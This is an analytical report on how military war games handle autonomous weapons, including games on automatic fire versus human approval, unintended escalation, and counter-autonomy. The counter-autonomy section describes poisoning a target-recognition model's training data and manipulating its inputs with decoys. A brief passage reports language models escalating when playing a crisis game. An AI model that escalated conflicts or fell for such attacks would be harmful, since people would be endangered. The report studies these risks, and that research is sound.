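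The shortage of qualified enemy players that GAO found also matters. A player who knows little about target-recognition software will probably try to shoot drones down and never think of deceiving them, even if the umpire would allow deception. This effect on counter-autonomy is an inference.

Secrecy probably makes these problems worse. An armed force has reason to hide how often its autonomous weapons err and how to defeat them. Designers without clearance for those facts have to use public estimates or treat the weapon as an ordinary piece, and designers with clearance may have to exclude players who lack it. *U.S. Air Force's WarMatrix*, a slide deck on the service's new wargaming software, lists classification among the barriers to better games. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that classified games still run largely without digital tools and that their organisers collect data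 in ways that prevent comparison between games. Neither source gives an example of secrecy removing an autonomous weapon from a game.

### From the game to a decision

The Defense Science Board's *Gaming, Exercising, Modeling, and Simulation* (January 2021) reported that the Pentagon had "pockets" of excellence in these methods, but that they were isolated and often lacked resources. The services used campaign models, computer models of a whole war, to help decide what to buy. The board found that these models could not properly handle fighting that spans land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, or produce answers quickly. Senior leaders had mixed confidence in them. The board considered the link between games and decisions especially weak, because the Pentagon lacked ways to bring insights from games into senior leaders' choices about requirements and purchases.

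These findings could help to explain why autonomy drops out when a game is built. A team that works out a good rule for machine error may have no easy way to share it with other teams. A designer also has little incentive to spend weeks on such a rule if the results will not affect what anyone buys. The Pentagon's incomplete repository would be little help. Wong and Heath found that its entries often lacked basic information about design, scenario and lessons. Three quarters of its users had viewed entries from other organisations, which suggests that people would borrow more if the records were better.

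The board did not itself connect this to autonomy. In its recommendation on experiments, it asks for robust representation of command and control, human cognitive effects, cyber, electronic and information warfare, and hostile acts short of war. Autonomous weapons are not on that list, though artificial intelligence appears elsewhere in the report as a technology for building better models. The task force received its last briefings in September 2019, so the report's information is older than its date suggests.

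Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) argues that AI will shorten the time for decisions in war, that competition will push armed forces to give machines more autonomy, and that the machines will make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. A mistake could start or widen a conflict before leaders understand what has happened. Leaders need to practise for such crises, but the group considers Pentagon gaming unfit for this because its designs are hard to repeat, its adjudication is unsound and its records are poor.

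The group's argument is plausible, but it adds little new evidence about the games. The group does not count games or examine how any particular game treats autonomous weapons. Its complaints about poor research, unsound adjudication and the retirement of hobby gamers closely resemble Wong and Heath's from five years earlier, so they may not be independent evidence that the problems persisted. GAO's open recommendations are better evidence that they did.

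The group's other article mostly discusses AI as a tool for running games, for example by writing scenarios, translating for players or helping umpires. It proposes a new centre under a "Wargaming Czar", who would report directly to the secretary, standardise data and publish an annual report on lessons from games. This could well make games easier to find and compare, but the Pentagon could carry out the whole proposal without letting players choose a control mode.

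### What has changed since 2021

The clearest change is in the Air Force, which first used WarMatrix in GE 26, with more than 150 participants. In its slides, the Air Force claims that the software cuts the time needed to develop games and operational plans by 70 to 80 per cent. The slides put a traditional game at 12 to 18 months, so if the cut applied to all of that time, a game would take roughly two and a half to five and a half months. The figure comes from the service that built the software, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, designers could run more games and vary uncertain numbers such as error rates.

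WarMatrix also partly addresses the problem of turn length. According to the slides, it adjudicates every engagement using simulation, whereas traditional games were disconnected from modelling and simulation. A model that works out each shot could easily include a rule about who authorises it. The slides mention a database of 22,000 platforms, orders in ordinary language and future games against an AI opponent, but no setting for human approval.

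Other changes could help indirectly, including the new training standards in three of the services. The tools the Air Force requested from industry in November 2025 may let players try new capabilities before the service deploys them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. That would make it easier to include weapons still in development. The Army War College is using language models to write detailed scenarios, according to its online journal, War Room (2026).

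The way game results inform decisions may also have improved, since the Air Force says that GE 26 produced insights for its secretary and chief of staff. It does not say what they decided. The evidence shows better tools and training in some services, but much less progress in sharing results between them. It does not establish whether more games now treat autonomy as a decision.

### The case for leaving autonomy out

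Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar of the Naval War College's War Gaming Department wrote partly in response to critics who call its methods outdated. They argue that games exist to explore how people decide under stress, against an opponent and with incomplete information. Games are useful for what players do and discuss when a carrier sinks or a plan fails, and calculating the losses more precisely usually does not improve that.

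Technology can even spoil a game. Players can question a human umpire who rules that a carrier has survived an attack, but people often accept the same ruling from a computer model, even though it may depend on guesses hidden in the code. This is a form of automation bias. Players may also start trying to beat the model. A simulation of a large battle needs programmed behaviour for each enemy ship and aircraft, and if that behaviour is wrong, a commander could change a war plan to defeat an enemy that exists only in the software. Compton and colleagues still see good uses for models, such as calculating likely engagements before a game or working out which sensors can detect which forces.

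They object to technology that runs the game, but they do not argue against including autonomous weapons in the scenario. A designer could extend their case to those weapons, however. A game has room for only so many rules, and time spent on how a battery's software classifies radar tracks leaves less for the commanders' decisions. Engineers can study the software better in tests and simulations.

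Choosing a control mode is itself a human decision. A commander who puts a battery on automatic does so under time pressure, against an enemy who may exploit the choice, and without knowing exactly how the software will behave. Compton and colleagues say games should explore these conditions. A game can represent the choice without a computer. A player could put a card marked "automatic" or "approval" beside the battery, and an umpire could roll an extra die to see whether the battery hits a friendly aircraft.

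Erik Lin-Greenberg's games on drones and escalation, which Cancian and colleagues describe, show that a simple change to the scenario can put an uncrewed aircraft at the centre of a human decision without simulating how it flies. He varied whether the aircraft that an enemy shot down was a drone or had a pilot and, if it had a pilot, what happened to the pilot. He then recorded how the players discussed their response.

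The reply is convincing, but only for some games. A choice of control mode belongs in a game if the player's real counterpart would make it, each option has a drawback, and the choice could change the answer to the sponsor's question. A player acting as theatre commander who had to set the mode for 200 batteries every turn would mostly be doing clerical work. The warning about false precision also applies to the umpire's die. If a designer invents a one-in-ten chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, officers may leave believing that this is the real risk of automatic fire. Designers can make this less likely by telling players that the number is an assumption and changing it between games.

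The Navy's games before the Second World War offer some support to both sides. Compton and colleagues cite them because they prepared commanders well despite being very simple, often played with model ships on a floor. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that everything in the war with Japan had come up in the games except the kamikaze attacks. A more exact model of Japanese aircraft probably would not have revealed that tactic, but an enemy player free to try something strange might have. Counter-autonomy in a game likewise depends on an inventive opponent and on rules that allow the opponent's tricks to work.

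Whether leaving out control modes is sound therefore depends on what the game is for:

| Game | Is the omission sound? |
|---|---|
| A historical game that gives officers practice in making decisions, such as one about Napoleonic warfare | Yes. They can gain this practice without learning about current weapons. |
| A political game about whether allies will join a war | Usually, unless a machine's mistake could start or widen the crisis. |
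| A logistics game about fuel and ports | Usually, unless the supply vehicles or the ports' defences act by themselves. |
| A campaign game about whether an invasion would succeed | Only if the outcome stays much the same when the designers use the losses expected under each mode. |
| A game about defending a base or ships against drones and missiles | No, if the defenders could fire automatically. The choice may decide both how many attackers get through and whether friendly aircraft survive. |
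| A planning or educational game for officers who will command autonomous weapons | No, if they will have to set or supervise the control mode themselves. |

A sound omission can become a mistake when someone uses the results for another purpose. Cancian and colleagues give a similar warning about using games built to educate players for analysis. They built their own game to find out whether China could successfully invade Taiwan. An official who used it to decide whether ships should fire their interceptors automatically would be relying on a table that gives the same results either way.

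## War games that included autonomy, and what they found

A few public war games give autonomy a real part, and in some of them players chose how much to delegate to machines. Most of these games took place before 2025, so their assumptions about what machines can do are dated. Their evidence about how people delegate, and how they respond to an enemy who has delegated, may stay useful for longer.

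### Remote control, autonomy and jamming

Tarraf and colleagues ran a tactical experiment to see how a war game could represent AI that did not yet exist, and what players would do with it. They chose a fight between US and Russian forces at the level of a company, which usually has about a hundred soldiers and a dozen armoured vehicles. This let players make decisions about single vehicles, which a campaign game is too large to allow. The participants played one baseline game and one with AI.

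In a tabletop game of this kind, a vehicle typically has to spot an enemy and fire, and then players roll a die and check a table to see whether it hits. RAND's extra rules covered remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and vehicles whose AI gave better knowledge of which forces were where. The enemy could use countermeasures such as jamming against them. Tarraf and colleagues based the rules partly on the US Army's plans, but also let some vehicles detect, identify and attack targets without a human, which the Army did not envisage.

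Compared with both the crewed and the fully autonomous vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. The radio link is probably the main reason. Suppose the Russian side jams the link as a remotely operated vehicle comes over a hill. Its operator, a kilometre or two back, loses the camera picture and can no longer spot a tank, recognise it as Russian or give the command to fire. The crew of an ordinary tank would lose contact with headquarters but could still see and shoot. A fully autonomous vehicle could also keep fighting, though it might shoot at the wrong thing. Even with a working link, remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, an article about a later game.

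Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often openly as bait. The scenario's fairly limited reconnaissance and artillery may explain this, because the Russian side could stay in place and wait. An attacker often discovers hidden vehicles only when they open fire. A vehicle without a crew can draw that first shot without loss of life and let the rest of the company see where to aim.

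This tactic may be less useful now. At Hohenfels in 2026, small reconnaissance drones found armoured vehicles by the dust they raised. A company with enough of those drones would have less need to sacrifice a vehicle, and the Russian side could not have stayed put safely.

The fully autonomous vehicles' good results also depend on the error rates in the rules, and nobody had combat data for those rates. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that future work could make the play and the representation of AI more realistic.

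The players' discussions may be more useful than the result. As both sides discussed what the vehicles could and could not do, they changed how they used the vehicles. They also identified limitations that engineers would have to reduce before commanders were likely to accept such vehicles, and capabilities that commanders would have to understand fully to use them well. RAND concluded that games that bring together operators and engineers could help the Army write requirements that industry can meet.

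In the experiment, a remote operator both drives the vehicle and decides when it fires, so the results do not settle whether a human should approve each shot. A vehicle could instead drive itself, find a target and send its supervisor a single picture with a request to fire. This would need much less radio capacity than live video, although jamming the request or the reply would still prevent the shot.

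Breaking Defense (2019) describes an earlier US Army game in which AI software coordinated a platoon of drones and ground robots. The software ran on several small servers spread across the vehicles, so the platoon could keep working if the enemy destroyed one server or cut it off. But the vehicles still shared a wireless network, so jamming could presumably disrupt them.

The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) is a game about submarine drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The Atlantic Council describes long-range autonomous underwater vehicles as cheap, expendable and harder to attribute than crewed submarines, but slower, less stealthy and worse at making decisions on the spot. Communication is poor under water even without jamming, so commanders cannot give these vehicles new tasks as readily as they can with aerial drones. Commanders therefore have to settle most questions of authority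 before launch, because a vehicle cannot refer difficult cases to its supervisor when it is out of contact.

### Control modes as signals

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, usually by convincing them that acting would fail or leave them worse off. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a war game to explore how deterrence might change when machines make some of the decisions, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong had also designed games about the dangers of trusting AI too much, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

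Once the fighting began, players in the deterrence game chose autonomous settings partly to show the other side how determined they were, whereas the air-base commander chose automatic fire to shoot faster. Because its players chose the control mode, the deterrence game reaches at least the third of the four degrees of inclusion.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, retells a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz that shows how an autonomy setting can work as a threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. Horowitz imagines that Kennedy could have programmed his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to get through, without waiting for his order. Soviet leaders who doubted Kennedy's nerve might have taken this threat more seriously, because it would no longer have depended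 on his nerve. Cold War strategists made the same point with the example of two drivers heading straight for each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window.

Nobody outside a ship can see whether its guns are on automatic. A government has to announce or demonstrate the setting, and the opponent may still think it is bluffing. Signalling is harder still if the opponent has also delegated decisions to machines, which RAND expects to understand human signals worse than people do, especially signals of de-escalation. If a government switched its ships back to human approval as a gesture of restraint, the opponent's software might not recognise the gesture or respond to it.

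RAND's players also gave reason to think that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. The reason may be that an opponent expects more retaliation for attacking a ship with 300 people aboard than for attacking an empty boat. That explanation is an inference, but it would also fit another RAND insight, that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The ally may care mainly that the United States is still defending it, while the enemy considers how the United States would respond to an attack.

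### Escalation that nobody ordered

The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in RAND's game, meaning the conflict intensified without anyone intending it. This can happen without any malfunction. Suppose two states, Blue and Red, have armed uncrewed boats in disputed waters, and both governments want to avoid a fight.

1. Blue wants to look determined, so it puts its boats on automatic. They will fire at any boat within 500 metres that is aiming a weapon radar at them.
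2. Red's boats automatically aim their weapon radar at any foreign boat that comes within 1 kilometre. They also return fire if anyone shoots at a Red boat.
3. A Blue boat swerves around a fishing vessel and heads towards a Red boat. When it is 1 kilometre away, the Red boat aims its radar at it.
4. The boats approach each other at a combined 20 metres a second. After 25 seconds they are 500 metres apart, and the Blue boat fires.
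5. Three seconds later, the other Red boats in range fire back.

The two sides are fighting 28 seconds after the Red boat aimed its radar. If a commander needs a minute to understand the situation and order a halt, the order comes too late. Every boat has followed its instructions, and each government can accuse the other of starting the fight. Each rule looks defensive on its own, but the combination is dangerous, and neither side could test it in advance because neither knew the other's rule.

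If Blue's boats had needed approval to fire, an operator would have had about 25 seconds to notice the fishing vessel and turn the boat away. An operator who hesitated too long might have lost the boat. Losing an uncrewed boat may be acceptable if it avoids a war, but risking a ship with a crew is a much harder choice.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, compares interactions between autonomous weapons to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. As Keating recounts it, trading programs reacted to one another without human intervention, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent in minutes before recovering in less than an hour. The damage from a similar chain of reactions between weapons would be harder to reverse.

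Machine speed can also cause trouble when humans make the final decision to fire. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar whom Keating interviewed, imagines that the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a long-range conventional missile, but the launch fails. Battle-management software then reassigns the target to a submarine close to the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but even if an American officer approved the new launch, the missile would arrive so soon that Chinese leaders would have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

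CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution later ran a game to test a possible remedy. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, drew up options for "confidence-building measures", which are rules that rivals adopt to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The options ranged from a US statement of norms to extensive negotiations with China. Existing rules fit uncrewed vessels badly. Some require precautions that a vessel without a crew cannot take, such as keeping a lookout day and night, and others explicitly cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, built the tabletop game, which was set six years ahead. In it, a US carrier group supports the Philippines in the South China Sea, and the US and China both deploy large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft.

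The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejects them or agrees and then breaks them, according to Breaking Defense. CNAS (2024) said, a little more cautiously, that unilateral adoption "could be beneficial". Shugart argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway, and that its vehicles would at least not add to the confusion.

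The encounter between Blue and Red supports his reasoning. If Blue's boats had followed a standing rule to stay 2 kilometres from foreign boats, the Blue boat would have turned away long before the Red boat aimed its radar, even though Red had no such rule. The protection would fail if Red's boats chased Blue's, or if Blue dropped the rule in a crisis to look determined. The result also rests on expert judgment in a game convened by the person who wrote the rules, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

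### Automatic fire or human approval

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough public experiment on the choice of control mode. The Stanford team, which includes Schneider, had 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds play a US-China crisis in 48 teams.

The players' briefing for the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* is set in 2026. A US carrier group is near the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese maritime militia vessels are manoeuvring dangerously close to it. Militia members fire light weapons at an American helicopter but hurt nobody. Crews are overworked, and their defences cannot respond quickly enough to the growing number of threats. The group's commander asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that connects the defences of all the ships, distinguishes friend from foe and prioritises targets.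 The system has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. It can run fully autonomously or leave the final decision to fire to a human, and full autonomy makes the defences 25 to 30 per cent more effective because they fire faster.

The players acted as senior officials advising the president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. They could recommend that the AI choose targets and fire, that the AI choose targets and a human fire, or that humans do both. They could also recommend one or more orders, such as holding fire unless fired upon.

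The researchers randomly varied two facts about the system. They told some teams that it had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 per cent. They also told some teams that the crew had only basic training, which included hands-on practice for some members, and told others that the crew was well trained and that engineers had tested the system under stress very similar to that of the crisis.

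Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. The result for accuracy is surprising because, if the ships faced 300 incidents, a system that was 99 per cent accurate would misjudge three, while one that was 70 per cent accurate would misjudge 90. Players may have considered any machine error too dangerous near Taiwan, or paid more attention to politics than to test results.

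The effect may also have been too small for the experiment to detect. In an earlier version with 107 players in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues saw signs that accuracy mattered, but the result was not statistically significant. They reported no effect with 48 teams, which counts against a very strong effect. But splitting 48 teams evenly leaves only 24 on each side of a comparison. If 12 of 24 teams chose automatic fire with the less accurate system and 18 of 24 with the more accurate one, the difference would be large enough to matter to an armed force but would still fall short of the usual standard for significance.

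The choices also leave out automatic fire with a human veto, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about on-the-loop control. The language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o also played the game, and they chose AI targeting with human firing more often than people did. But those models are now old, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) saw less escalation among AI players than they had expected from earlier studies.

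Hoover was still running a version of this game in autumn 2025, this time with players on the Chinese side. Keating took part alongside political staffers and China specialists. In the game, his group advised Xi Jinping on a similar AI system, which had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, they switched it on but required a human to give the final order to fire. Keating reports that every group did the same and kept to this decision however dangerous the crisis became.

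This seems to conflict with RAND's game, in which players changed the autonomous settings to signal resolve, but the situations differed. RAND's players were managing forces during a conflict and used more aggressive settings to influence the enemy. Hoover's players were recommending the first use of an untested system in a standoff, before war had begun. It would be useful to know whether they would switch to automatic fire once missiles were arriving. The 2025 result comes from a participant's account in the press, without a published count of groups, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

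### Misfires by script and by die

In the second move of Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the president has put the new system on automatic fire, regardless of what the team recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer opens fire on militia vessels and causes many Chinese casualties. For some teams, China then claims the seas around Taiwan as its internal waters and moves to control the island's airspace. For others, China condemns the attack and announces military exercises, but calls for calm and withdraws its vessels from around the carrier group.

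China's behaviour affected the teams' responses, whereas the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no effect in the first move. Teams also tended to be consistent, with an estimated 94 per cent probability of an aggressive response after an aggressive first move and 65 per cent after a de-escalatory one. The label "aggressive" is broad and includes gathering intelligence and letting humans choose the targets and fire. The researchers call their classification subjective and use it only for comparisons.

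This game includes machine error, as the fourth degree of inclusion requires, but players cannot make it more or less likely. The misfire happens whether teams chose or rejected automatic fire, so the experiment can show how people respond to a machine's mistake, but not whether human approval would have prevented it. The same caution applies to Keating's game. His group insisted on human approval, and a few days later the system malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway. This does not show that approval is useless, because the misfire was part of the script.

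*REAIM War Game* describes a game for a summit on responsible military AI (REAIM), which de Nooijer and Stolk created for the Dutch foreign and defence ministries. Mistakes in the game happen by chance. The game was meant to teach students what AI can and cannot do in war, so it provides rules to examine but no experimental result. Players represent two fictional countries, companies, an insurgent group, a drug cartel, cyber criminals and non-governmental organisations. They play three turns of 6 to 12 months each, separated by jumps of several years so that they can try more advanced AI.

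Teams attach AI capabilities to their units and keep them hidden until they use them. For example, a team might order a drone swarm to attack boats in a harbour and reveal an AI capability that helps the swarm recognise targets. Its opponents might object that the harbour is full of civilian vessels. If the facilitator hears both sides and puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, the team needs to roll a 6 or lower on a ten-sided die. The further the roll is from the target number, the better or worse the side effects tend to be.

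A roll of 0 counts as ten and is the worst result. The player then rolls again, and a 6, 7, 8, 9 or 0 produces a "critical miss", which may include a fatal error in the use of AI. Each order therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a critical miss (one in ten times one in two). If six factions each gave two orders a turn on one map, they would give 36 orders over three turns and have about two critical misses. Players would therefore probably see something go badly wrong, which suits a teaching game.

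The chance of a critical miss is 5 per cent for both a drone swarm that chooses its own targets and a platoon of soldiers without any AI, and putting a human in the loop does not change it. A player can argue that close supervision should improve the odds, and the facilitator can raise the target number in response, but the chance of a critical miss stays the same. To make the control mode a real choice, the facilitator could count a critical miss only if a second roll is 6 or higher for a swarm on automatic fire, or 9 or higher (a 9 or a 0) for one that needs approval. Approval would then reduce the chance to 2 per cent. The numbers would be invented, but players would have a reason to discuss how much to delegate.

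### Why RAND and CSIS reached different results

CSIS games from early 2023 appear to contradict RAND. The main result of CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is that different levels of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. CSIS presents this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They represented Green, a nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS invented the countries to reduce the influence of players' opinions about China or Russia. The crisis worsened over three rounds. It began as a standoff, and then Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third round, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases with conventional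 weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information, except that only one group's intelligence estimate included how advanced Purple's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The choices did not differ significantly between the groups, and most players in both combined several kinds of response.

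In the CSIS game, Purple's moves were fixed in advance and were the same for both groups, so the game tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI. A chain of reactions between machines could not occur, because Purple was going to escalate regardless of what the players or their weapons did. RAND's players, by contrast, could change the settings of their systems, and the speed of those systems affected what happened.

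| Game | What players decided | What the designers varied | Could a machine's action change the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's deterrence game | Autonomous settings, among other moves | No comparison group reported | Yes, and it led to unintended escalation |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Rules for using the AI weapon, then a response to its misfire | Accuracy, crew training and China's behaviour | Yes, but the same misfire happened to every team |
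| CSIS | Responses to Purple and which parts of its military network to target | Knowledge of Purple's AI | No, Purple's moves were fixed |

Both results could be correct. A government may choose the same mix of diplomacy and military pressure regardless of what it knows about a rival's AI, and the settings on its ships may still start a fight it did not want.

CSIS also gives a theoretical argument against fears of a "flash war". Wars are rare, so software that learns from past events should usually treat an ambiguous move, such as the arrival of more surveillance aircraft, as routine. A human will almost certainly be involved too, since senior leaders are unlikely to leave every decision in a crisis to an algorithm. This argument is reasonable for software that advises leaders, but much weaker for the boats in the invented encounter. They fire after measuring a distance and detecting a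 radar, without predicting whether war is coming, and senior leaders hear about it only afterwards.

The groups in the CSIS games differed more in their discussions than in their choices. The group that did not know how advanced Purple's AI was wanted more diplomatic contact and worried that Purple's systems would misread its surveillance flights. CSIS says the uncertainty had "a significant impact on group decisionmaking". With only 29 players, the statistical test could easily have missed a real but moderate difference in their choices. Players who discussed the crisis in the same room probably also influenced each other, so their choices provide less evidence than 29 independent answers would.

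### What one or two plays can show

CSIS complains that claims about AI and escalation have relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games "designed more for gaining perspective than for evaluating strategy". The criticism fits RAND's deterrence game, which RAND calls exploratory. The game shows that players and designers could produce unintended escalation under one set of rules. A single play could lead to escalation even if the chance were only one in ten, so the game does not show how often this would happen. It also leaves open whether escalation would have occurred with human approval.

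RAND's tactical experiment has the same limitation. It compared one baseline game with one AI game, so a few lucky rolls or a better plan could explain a difference in losses. The observation that remotely operated vehicles were easy to exploit is more convincing than any score would be, because the radio link plausibly explains it and players on both sides could explain what they were doing. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, similarly argues that much of the value of games played only once or twice lies in how players reach their decisions. This includes professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that may never come up in an interview.

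To test whether automatic fire makes unintended escalation more likely, researchers would have to combine the two approaches. Live players would control both sides, which the CSIS games did not allow. Half the games would permit automatic fire and half would require human approval, with everything else the same. Suppose escalation that neither side wanted occurred in six of ten automatic games and two of ten approval games. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the result would be suggestive at best. With 12 of twenty against four of twenty, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 45.

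Forty games with senior officials would be expensive, but a single encounter between a few ships might take an hour, and Lamparth and colleagues recruited 48 teams. No later public game seems to have repeated RAND's result on machine speed by running many short encounters like this. Hoover's game from autumn 2025 suggests that people remain reluctant to choose automatic fire, but its misfire was scripted, so the game cannot test what effect that reluctance has.

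## Counter-autonomy and how a game can represent it

In the games with scripted misfires, the machine fails by itself, but a capable enemy would also try to make it fail. The Defense Science Board's *Counter Autonomy* (2020) defines counter-autonomy broadly enough to include corrupting the machine's data or breaking into its software, as well as shooting it down. The definition covers attacks on both drones and software that acts by itself, such as a program that assigns targets.

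### A gap the board reported twice

Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered the study in June 2018, according to Inside Defense. The task force had to assess the current state of US counter-autonomy and how it might look 30 years later, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It "struggled to find programs" on the subject. Agencies worked hard to field their own autonomous systems and gave "very little attention" to countering an enemy's. The main exception was defence against drones, which had many programmes, but the board considered that too narrow.

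The board's finding about programmes makes it more likely that war games leave out counter-autonomy, because game designers take many of their ideas and numbers from such programmes. It does not show that games leave it out, because the board did not examine them. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. In *DSB Reports*, the board's list of publications, only the executive summary has a public reference number, and the recommendation on intelligence is withheld from that summary.

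Two of the public recommendations apply directly to training and games. The board wanted the armed services to create an opposing force "that mimics adversary autonomy" and to set up red teams for counter-autonomy, which play the attacker to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. It also wanted a senior official for counter-autonomy, separate from the leaders of autonomy programmes and equal to them in authority, so that each side would think independently.

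The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) had asked for much of this four years earlier. It called for a standing red team and for opposing forces with both autonomous systems and the means of countering them. It compared the problem to cyber and electronic warfare, where the United States concentrated on attack, neglected its own defences and later spent large sums patching them. It also warned against assuming that the enemy would behave like the United States, since many adversaries will probably accept fewer limits on lethal autonomy. An opposing force that follows this advice needs different rules about when its machines may fire, as well as foreign-looking drones.

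### The points of attack

An enemy can attack an autonomous system at several points, and each calls for a different treatment in a game.

| Point of attack | What goes wrong | How a game can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A gun, missile or collision destroys it | An ordinary roll to hit |
| Communication link | It cannot receive orders or send pictures | A roll for whether the link holds |
| Sensors | It detects something false or misses something real | A chance that it fires at a decoy |
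| Training data | It learned a wrong pattern before the war | A hidden weakness that the umpire sets before play |
| Software | It stops working or obeys a false instruction | A rare event that affects every copy at once |
| Operator's trust | The crew switches it off or ignores its warnings | The player's own decision, without a die |

Software that recognises tanks usually learns from training data made up of thousands of labelled pictures. If an enemy puts misleading pictures among them, the software may later overlook certain tanks. This tampering happens long before the battle, so a player cannot order it halfway through a game. The umpire has to put the weakness in place beforehand and let the players discover it.

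Trust is the one point of attack that a war game can represent better than a simulation, because the trust is the players' own. A commander whose battery has twice wasted ammunition on decoys may go back to approving every shot, even when the third raid is real. The designer can watch players make that decision, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate its probability.

Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a DARPA research programme on such attacks, thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the flow of data and the communication links.

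It is uncertain how well the subtler attacks would work in war. According to DARPA's *SABER*, a page about Bastian's programme, researchers had shown by 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate the system. But they have mostly tested such attacks in conditions much tidier than a battlefield, and the risks to military systems in use "remain largely unknown". A game would therefore be misleading if these attacks always succeeded or always failed.

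There is some disagreement about how special these weaknesses are. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, though the consequences grow because forces come to depend on it. If that is right, designers can adapt their existing rules for cyber attacks and jamming. The conclusion seems less convincing for decoys that exploit how software recognises objects, since nobody has to break into a computer to use them.

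### Beyond shooting down drones

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the autonomous weapon now includes the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. On this view, a force that only shoots down drones leaves an important part of the weapon intact. For example, a program might assign 20 drones to 20 fuel depots. If the defender's guns stop 17 of the drones, three depots burn and the program can assign another 20 drones the next day. If fake depots fool the program instead, all 20 drones may crash into empty fields without the defender firing a shot.

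Jamming does little to a drone that needs no communications link, but guns still work against it, even after the enemy has learned to recognise the fake depots. The board's chairman, Eric Evans, accepted that existing weapons may be adequate against some autonomous threats.

An enemy whose machines fall for decoys will try to fix them. Counter-counter-autonomy means keeping an autonomous system working despite such attacks. (The board's summary uses the term loosely, once for protecting American systems and once for something adversaries do to them.) The automatic guns at the air base show how the contest can develop:

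1. The attacker sends cheap decoys, and the battery wastes ammunition on them.
2. The defender adds a camera, so that the battery checks what its radar has found before it fires.
3. The attacker comes in fog, when the camera sees little.
4. The defender requires human approval in fog and accepts that more drones will get through.

The board's 2016 study recommended a "ladder" of red teaming, in which each round starts from what the other side learned in the last one. It cited stealth as a model for the wider effort, since the Pentagon has long managed both hiding and detecting aircraft through one community. A game that runs only once may end after the decoys have worked as a surprise but before the other side can adapt, and its players would then trust decoys too much.

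### What became of the recommendations

By 2026, opposing forces had many more drones. A photograph in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) shows a swarm of 40 flown in May 2019 by the resident opposing force at the National Training Center in the Californian desert. The board's second report came later, so it cannot have prompted that swarm. Small Wars Journal reported that the centre has since used a system that can fly up to 150 drones from one control station, but still called the Army's steps limited.

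Growth at Hohenfels was faster. Brigadier General Terry Tillis, who commands the Army's training in Europe, said his centre went from about 400 uncrewed systems to almost 2,000 in its latest rotation (White, 2026, *How the Army’s training ‘crucible’ bases are changing*). A year earlier, German airspace restrictions had held the numbers down, and some US units had arrived without any drones they knew how to use.

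These forces mimic an enemy with many drones much better than an enemy with autonomy. DroneXL (2026) reported that the opposing force at Hohenfels would use "1,900 autonomous systems" against an airborne brigade in the exercise Saber Junction. But its equipment included first-person-view drones, which a pilot typically steers by watching live video. In a US Army article, DVIDS's *OPFOR Soldiers refine sUAS skills during Drone Validation Course at JMRC* (2026), an instructor who teaches the opposing force to fly drones said that the terrain makes it very hard for ground stations to reach distant drones by radio. Drones that needed no link could operate behind the hills there, so a visiting brigade might learn to feel safe in places where a more autonomous enemy would find it.

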